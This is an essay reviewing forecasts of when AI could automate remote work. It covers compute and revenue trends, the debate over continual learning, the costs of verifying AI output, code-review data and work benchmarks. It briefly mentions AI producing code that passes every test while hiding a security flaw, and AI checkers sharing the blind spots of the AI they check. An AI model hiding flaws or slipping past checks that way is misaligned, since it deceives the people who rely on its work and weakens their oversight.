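Hardware has also grown much faster than his 20-year date requires. Getting from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years requires about 66% growth a year. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In January 2026 it passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If capacity keeps growing 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, it will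 match all human brains in 2031 or 2032 on Erdil's figures, and reach his 10²⁶ between 2033 and 2035. It would match the billion remote workers in 2028, or around 2030 if only a fifth of the chips did paid work.

These dates assume that spending keeps rising rapidly. At that pace, a tenfold error in the figure for the brain moves the date by only two or two and a half years. If spending stopped growing and only the price of computing fell, the same error would move it by a decade or more.

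### How many agents the hardware could run

Epoch AI has since estimated the number of AI workers directly, without reference to the brain. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be built with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The full report gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents can work at night and on weekends, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

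This is surprisingly close to Erdil's assumption of one H100 per worker. If capacity grows at the rates above, the world will have the equivalent of 100 to 160 million H100s at the end of 2027. Dividing that by the number of agents gives about 0.5 to 5 H100s per agent, so Erdil's figure was a reasonable guess for the best models but far too high for cheap ones. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, or more than ten per H100.

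Operations per second may not be the right unit for this work. An agent with a long history needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, so Epoch AI now has an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cautions that a GB300 handled only about half the predicted load when Epoch AI checked the index with a real model. Nvidia's next platform should also bring a smaller gain per chip, about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300.

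The hardware part of Erdil's case has weakened. By 2028 there could be enough chips to run agents for more hours than all US knowledge workers put in, if data centres are ready for them. But it is unclear whether those agents could do the work. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. If models still fall short of that standard in 2028, a shortage of chips will not be a good explanation.

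### What a chip earns

The part of the argument about revenue per chip has held up better. Erdil divided the AI industry's revenue in early 2025, in the low tens of billions of dollars, by the low millions of H100 equivalents then in use, and got about $10,000 a year for each, close to world output per person. The figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, although models had improved enormously. He saw no reason to expect it to rise dramatically before AI automated most of the economy, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell.

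By Stewart's figures for 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, OpenAI's at $40 billion, and that of six leading Chinese companies at $11 billion in total. If the world had the equivalent of 24 to 27 million H100s by the middle of the year, as the growth rates above imply, these eight companies were earning $4,000 to $5,000 a year per H100 equivalent. The true figure is higher because the total leaves out Google, Microsoft and many others, but those companies would need to be earning well over $100 billion a year from AI to bring it back to $10,000.

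Dividing by all the world's chips understates what the companies that build the best models earn per chip, because most of the chips belong to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that share still applied in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic earned between $13,000 and $22,000 per H100 equivalent. That may be more than in 2025, but it is far short of the increase of several orders of magnitude that Erdil thought unlikely.

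Revenue per dollar spent looks better for the AI companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Li and Bye put the recent growth in leading developers' revenue at fivefold. Falling prices complicate all such comparisons, because if competition halves the price of an hour of AI work, a chip can do twice as much work and earn the same.

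### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

Erdil also estimates a date by extrapolating Nvidia's revenue, which he prefers to the trend behind forecasts like Barnett's. He argues that people who say AI has little left to learn are extrapolating from how impressive it seems, but no one knows how impressive a system must be to do all remote work. Labour's share of the US economy is at least measurable, and extrapolating it gives a century or more. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and its customers include both AI laboratories and the large technology companies.

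His endpoint was Nvidia revenue of $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays for work that can be done remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033. He doubted that it would, because annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter since early 2023, which meant the percentage rate was falling. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he thought was too pessimistic. He drew a curve between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling of revenue.

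He used the internet as a precedent. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling ten times in ten years. In the roughly 25 years after the dotcom crash, it doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

The curve is easy to reproduce. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024 was $35.1 billion, an annual rate of $140 billion, which would have to double a little over seven times to reach $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, reaching $20 trillion takes 28 years.

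Over the next two years, revenue instead kept pace with the constant-growth projection that Erdil considered unrealistic. NVIDIA (2025) reported $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% on the year. For the quarter to October 2026 the figure was $115.8 billion, up 103%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Annualised revenue rose by about $78 billion in that last quarter, nearly four times the earlier quarterly increase. The linear projection was clearly wrong, and the predicted slowdown has not happened so far.

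| Revenue and assumed growth | Reaches $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Nvidia from October 2024, slowing by 30% per doubling | Early 2050s |
| Nvidia from October 2026, slowing by 30% per doubling | About 2040 |
| Nvidia from October 2026, at the average of the past two years (82% a year) | Early 2033 |
| Nvidia from October 2026, at the past year's rate (103%) | Early 2032 |
| Leading AI developers, fivefold a year | Late 2029 |

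The second row should worry supporters of the long view, because it keeps Erdil's assumption that growth will slow and changes only the starting figure to the newer one, yet the date moves more than ten years earlier. The last row extends Li and Bye's projection that leading developers will have annualised revenue of about $1 trillion at the end of 2027. It shows how much the date depends on the choice of trend, which was Erdil's original complaint.

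Nvidia's revenue also reflects what companies spend in the hope that AI will do valuable work. That spending can grow faster than the work AI does for a while, but not forever. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they will have to borrow, find new investors or earn more from AI to keep increasing their spending. If only 20% of the hardware that Li and Bye project were serving paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, and they say that demand may not grow fast enough. Assuming current prices is also generous, because prices have been falling quickly.

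Erdil's forecast of a slowdown could therefore still come true, but Nvidia's managers and suppliers are preparing for the opposite. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and to $390 billion in the next. It attributed the second increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory.

### Whether AI research could break the trend

Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that progress will suddenly accelerate once AI can improve its own software. First, a researcher's job is messier than writing code and thinking about results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Second, progress also needs data and computing power for experiments, and a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips. Third, many of the best software improvements work only at very large scale, so they may stop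 coming if the amount of hardware stops growing.

He admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. A later Epoch AI report adds another obstacle, that it is hard to divide research among millions of workers and then combine the results.

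METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate falls well short of that tenfold jump. It is still some evidence against Erdil's view, because he did not expect a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. But it doesn't show whether software alone is enough, since computing power was also growing quickly.

He instead finds a broader feedback loop plausible. AI automates many kinds of work, the extra output pays for more chips, factories and data collection, and these produce better AI. This could lead to explosive growth, but only late in the process, so it does little to bring forward the full automation of remote work.

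### Surveys of experts

Large surveys have often produced dates as late as Erdil's or later. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is close to Erdil's median of about 2045, but the survey set a higher bar because it included physical tasks, while his forecast covers only remote work.

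Other participants forecast the full automation of labour, meaning the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for all tasks. This is very odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people think of an occupation as more than its tasks, as Imas does when he argues that a job's tasks are not separable. Or perhaps they give later dates after thinking about specific occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Either way, the dates depend heavily on wording that should hardly matter, so neither deserves much weight by itself.

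The forecasts also change quickly. A similar survey the year before produced dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts became 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year.

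## The case that AI must first learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has invested in Mechanize, thinks AI can't take over whole jobs mainly because it can't learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay published on his Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025, he argues that people are useful at work mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A language model can't do this over months, because it starts each session afresh.

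His evidence came from his own business. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short, text-only tasks, so they should suit a language model, yet he rated the results five out of ten. The models improved within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions could be good. But the improvement was gone by the next session, so he still hired people for the work.

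He compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by having each student try to play, fail and leave written advice for the next, who has never touched the instrument. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt.

Patel concludes that if AI progress stopped, AI would automate many separate tasks, but less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said that even in that case companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years. Patel's figure is a guess, and it would still allow for up to 25 million lost jobs among the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

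The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives two dates on which Patel would take an even bet:

- **2028:** AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
- **2032:** AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. A video editor, for example, would know his preferences and his audience as well after six months as a human editor would.

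He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but seven years seemed long enough to find one, since the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier. He also thought a breakthrough would become less likely after 2030, when companies could no longer increase training computation fourfold a year. If it hadn't come by then, he thought the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

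### What the companies' training suggests

Patel added a second argument in December 2025, in an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were buying practice environments like Mechanize's to teach models individual skills, such as building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to practice with every program they might use before they start work. If models will soon learn by themselves, Patel argues, most of this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

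Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the small tasks change from day to day. Building a training program for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn from a few words of explanation.

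He makes the same argument about robotics. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so he thinks the machines are good enough but lack the right learning algorithm. If he is right, two of the four gaps have largely the same cause, and an AI that learned as people do would mostly close both.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered the point about training in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said the aim was never to teach a model every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects training on a broad range of tasks to bring the same kind of generalisation.

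The macrophage example is more convincing than the inference from company spending. A company that expected to have a model that learned far better in two years would still train its current model to use Excel, because customers will pay for that skill in the meantime.

### Extending language models or replacing them

Several well-known researchers agree that AI lacks something basic, but they disagree about what it is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes one of the most radical positions. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he says that a model whose weights never change after release isn't learning, whatever users put in its context window. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

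He bases this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. For this reason he calls synthetic training data "a big mistake". His argument counts against Mechanize's simulated offices, although Mechanize's plan also ends with models learning from real work.

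The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that trains on something new loses much of what it knew. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving each weight its own learned limit on how far one example can move it, and by continually adding new units to the network during training. Javed thinks these algorithms could work for language models, but only for new ones trained with them from scratch. That requirement may cause less delay than it seems to, since AI companies regularly train new models anyway. Sutton and Javed still have to show that the method works at the scale of language models, which they hope to do in the next couple of years.

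Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that to plan, a machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the machine's actions would change. LeCun expects machines to learn much of this model by observation, for instance from video. Sutton also wants agents to learn a world model, but he stresses learning from the results of their own actions.

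Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning. He attributes the problem to poor generalisation. The Dwarkesh Podcast summary of his November 2025 interview quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". On this view, models learn poorly at work because they generalise poorly, and a model that could draw the right lesson from a few examples would need far less practice in any job. The interview's title refers to a move from an age of scaling to an age of research, which suggests he thinks larger models alone won't be enough.

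Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, is closer to the view that language models can be extended. Transformer reports that he expects a major change in their algorithms and thinks continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. In October 2025 he said that AGI was still a decade off and called AI agents slop. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Karpathy had changed his mind about how useful coding agents were, but not necessarily about whether they still needed to learn.

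### Whether automated researchers could find the method

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied to Patel's June essay that they agreed about almost everything except the date. He put even odds on humanlike learning at work by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028 and then speed up research so much that a method otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive within the year. In his group's scenario, *AI 2027*, a crude form of this learning comes first. An AI company retrains its model every week, and later every day, on new data that includes records of its work.

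Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning ability could discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. But an inventor can build a machine that has an ability the inventor lacks. Patel's objection is stronger if research requires months of learning from failed experiments, as much of it probably does.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also replied to the essay, expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same computation would therefore quickly become far more capable than anyone. He thinks companies will automate research with AI that learns less efficiently, using much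 more data than a person needs and lessons that every copy of the model can share.

### Whether tasks fail for other reasons

Greenblatt also doubted that AI usually failed at work because it didn't learn. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match what a human software engineer did in three hours, which is too short for much learning on the job. He blamed poor agency and general confusion instead. He thought some extra training would probably fix AI's performance on Patel's podcast tasks, but companies hadn't turned that training into an easy-to-use product.

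Greenblatt thinks the remaining difference between human and machine learning is one of degree. People are better at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn more from each example, though models were improving at both.

Some evidence for his view soon appeared. Wiblin says that coding agents became good enough for significant projects in late 2025, although he saw no progress on continual learning or world models. His best explanation is that more data and computing power made mistakes at each step rarer. But Patel had already treated programming as a special case, because so much of what a programmer needs to know is in the code.

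Wiblin makes another point that favours Patel. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people who have never seen the code. He thinks someone who knew the software well might need only a tenth of that time in some cases. If so, an AI that beats a newcomer could still be far behind the experienced employee it would have to replace.

Revenue is another test of this argument. In December 2025 Patel expected that by 2030 AI companies would make significant progress on continual learning and models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. AI without continual learning is evidently worth more than Patel thought. Still, he puts knowledge workers' wages in the tens of trillions of dollars, so $200 billion is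 at most about 1% of the wages he thinks AI would have to replace.

### Whether long context and notes are enough

Another reply is that models don't need humanlike learning if they can look up what they need. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to flight, since engineers built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap their wings. A model with a large context window and good notes might do the job without changing its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context.

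*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a point-by-point response, suggests practical fixes for several of Patel's complaints. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model his style, he could save some and give them to the model at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that the coding agent Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of earlier work left out the reason for the change. The response proposes recording the reason in a code comment, as people do. These fixes work best when someone can put the lesson into words or examples, and Patel's saxophone example is meant to show that some lessons can't be passed on that way.

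Patel and Amodei argued about this in their interview. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that it hadn't spent a year at the company. Patel replied that a codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took that as support for his view, because it meant that a model could read in one session what a new engineer spends six months learning. Both points are reasonable. Reading can replace months of experience if people have written down what they learned, but it is unclear how much of an editor's or a manager's knowledge is written down.

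The amount of text is also a problem. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, takes in 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens. That is twenty times a million-token context window, without counting video. Amodei sees training and running models with longer windows as an engineering problem, not a research one. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, also favoured this route but was less confident. The commenter wrote that long contexts were too expensive and that models gained a lot from the first few examples but little from later ones.

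### Predictions that the problem will soon be solved

Anthropic's staff have made the boldest public predictions about continual learning. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei said there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also thought AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without it.

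Anthropic's researchers may know of results that outsiders haven't seen, but the company also benefits when people expect rapid progress. It is also unclear what would count as a solution. One of Amodei's proposed methods is a longer context window, which Sutton would not call learning. Patel expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026, but he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. If that release happens, both Douglas and Patel could claim to have been right.

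Patel's video editor is a better test, because an AI passes only if an employer would be as happy with it as with a person after six months of working together. When pressed for a date, Amodei put roughly even odds on one to three years, or 2027 to 2029.

In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel repeated that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people while it depended on notes between sessions. He gave no new dates. He now expected the leading company's advantage to grow, because a widely used model would learn from more work, and replacing it would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. In December he had doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market, since rivals would soon copy its method.

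He also pointed out that giving each user a model with its own weights could be expensive. Chips run a model efficiently only when they handle many requests with the same weights at once, more than 2,400 by his estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. A large company could send enough requests to its own version, but a single user with personal weights might need over a hundred times as much computing power for the same work. Small add-ons to a shared model could avoid much of this cost, but they may not be able to hold everything an employee learns. In that case, an AI could learn a small firm's work and still cost more than the person who does it now.

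## The case that checking and reorganising work, not ability, is the limit

Barnett, Erdil and Patel all start from what AI cannot yet do. Other researchers disagree with that starting point and argue that AI can already produce more work than companies can use, because somebody has to check it, take responsibility for it and change how the rest of the company operates. If they are right, better memory or vision would mostly add to the output that people already struggle to get through.

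### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this idea into a model in which every task has two costs:

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private data. In the second, w is the wage of the person who checks the work, S is that person's experience, and t is the time until the true result is clear. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. Doubling the computing power halves the first cost but does not change the second.

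A company automates a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its safety budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones, depending on whether each is met.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Finding a mathematical proof |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a large program that passes every test but hides a security flaw |
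| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Setting a company's long-term strategy |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the second zone, which they expect to grow as computing gets cheaper. A company may use AI there anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the damage. Stricter liability would shrink the zone by making companies willing to pay more for checking.

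They also expect experienced checkers to become scarce, because beginners learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over. The evidence for this is mixed. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored how much of each US occupation's work AI could do at successive stages, then compared employment in early 2023 and early 2026. Occupations whose scores rose more did not lose employment overall, but their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise on a 100-point scale. Most of that decline was in office and customer-service jobs, and it was concentrated among young people without a degree. Technical occupations, where many future checkers of AI work would presumably train, contributed little. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline.

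Companies could make verification cheap by using AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence because both models may miss the same mistakes, as can happen when one model grades another in training.

The verification formula has no term for how often the AI is wrong. It also includes waiting time in the burden of checking, because the checker remains responsible until the result is known, but the same is true of human work. A fund manager's decisions take years to prove right or wrong, and firms still employ fund managers. There must be some reason AI's work needs more checking than a person's, and the obvious candidates are that people trust AI less and cannot hold it responsible.

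Trust does appear elsewhere in the model. Catalini and colleagues measure harmful output as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share of it that people can check, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the AI follows human intentions. With 1,000 units of AI labour, s at 0.4 and τ at 0.9, 60 units are harmful. If τ is 1, none are, however little people check. So in their model a sufficiently trustworthy AI needs no checking, and staying within instructions is part of autonomy, one of the four missing abilities. Catalini and colleagues also accept that AI's uneven abilities make checking more expensive, because fluent writing hides the AI's failures.

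Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these formulas. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper but suspected that its theory sections were there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument. The distinction between producing work and checking it is still useful, and it doesn't depend on the formulas.

### Liability and reorganisation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from building products, adopting them and reorganising work around them. AI methods may improve every month, but the later stages depend on how fast people and institutions change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric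 motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous and somebody is liable for them. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection first. This is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but the tool didn't work, so a hospital that rejects it isn't being slow to reorganise.

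Company surveys are ambiguous in the same way. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that the share of companies reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this while companies are still reorganising, but so would Patel if the tools can't do whole jobs. Studies that follow the work from one stage to the next are more useful, and the best of them are about software.

### One company's attempt to double its output

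In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

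Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, based on each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, with colleagues in the same month used to remove company-wide changes. About 12% came when a developer started using AI and the rest as use accumulated. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The company also set no limit on AI spending, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

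The increase seems to reflect real work. The typical pull request got larger, whereas it would have got smaller if engineers were splitting their work to hit the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

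This is strong evidence that checking became harder, but not that it limited output. The company got round the shortage by letting software do much of the reviewing, and the extra code went into the product. It also reorganised much faster than factories did when they electrified, as automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. A hospital or a bank could not change its rules so easily.

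It is less clear what the company lost. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. If AI reviewers miss the same flaws as AI authors, as Catalini et al. predict, the damage might not show up in these measures for years.

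### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much larger group of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the current year were probably using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes.

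| Stage of work | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Excluding agents that work alone, commits rose by about 140%, far more than the 30% rise in releases. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which is slightly unfair because the 180% includes those agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues did not estimate the agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly.

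Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, half the value in Barnett's pessimistic case for the whole economy. In the formula Barnett used, an elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If AI's contribution and human effort start with equal weights, even an unlimited supply of AI work multiplies that stage's output by at most 2^(1/3), or 1.26.

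The elasticity measures how much people still matter at each stage, but not the reason they matter. A company may need people because it wants a person to approve the release, or because AI can't do what the release requires. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to complete because AI isn't good at them.

The table suggests that review is only part of the explanation. The gain shrinks by a factor of about six between lines of code and commits, before a colleague would normally review anything, perhaps partly because AI writes longer code than people do. It shrinks by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases, where review takes place.

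Demand may be a further limit. The number of new apps has generally risen in four large app stores since mid-2025, though by very different amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any store. A larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether customers are slow to discover them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

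### Slow checking or missing ability

Some of the evidence from He and colleagues points to slow checking. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. They went through no more rounds of revision, though, and worse code should have needed more, so He and colleagues conclude that overloaded reviewers caused the delay. But overloaded reviewers may also approve poor code without asking for changes, and about half of all pull requests at the company received a human approval with no comment.

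Other data on revisions point the opposite way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say that the size and number of pull requests strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews, and one complains that the AI "doesn't have the context". Hiring more reviewers would help with the strain on attention, but the missing context is a lack of knowledge about the job, which Patel would call a failure to learn.

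Many open-source projects barely review AI-assisted work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Demirer and colleagues also relied mainly on public GitHub projects, where releases still rose much less than code. If much of this work gets no review, waiting for review can't be the main reason it goes unreleased.

The company that He and colleagues studied provides similar evidence. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Every engineer had the same target and tools. Older code probably depends more on undocumented decisions that long-serving staff remember, which would make the smaller gain a problem of AI's ability. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues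 could not separate the two explanations.

Patel argues that large companies have not transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are too set in their ways. Companies hire new people all the time without reorganising, and an AI that could do what a new employee does should fit into the same job. This is a good argument that reorganisation is not the main obstacle in ordinary office work, but it is weaker where the law requires a responsible person.

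The ability and checking explanations also overlap. A manager checks a trusted colleague's work less than a beginner's, and a more reliable AI would likewise need less checking. Slow review today could therefore be partly due to AI's limited ability.

An experiment could test whether checking or ability is the limit. A company could give randomly chosen teams all the experienced reviewers they need, hide whether a person or an AI wrote each change, and follow the work through to release. If reviewers accept AI-written changes unaltered about as often as those of experienced colleagues, and releases then catch up with pull requests, checking was the limit. If reviewers have to keep rewriting or finishing the AI's work, and releases barely rise, the AI lacks the necessary ability.

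## How much paid digital work AI can complete from start to finish

Several tests measure ability more directly by giving AI a complete piece of paid digital work and comparing the result with a professional's. Slow reviewers and company rules do not affect the scores. In February 2026, the top scores on the three main tests were 4% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents, so anyone who followed only one of them could badly misjudge how close AI was to replacing office workers.

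### How the tests work

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI mostly from old freelance jobs. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the team hired 358 people on the freelance marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, the team had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. On average, a project took 29 hours and cost $633. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects were very large.

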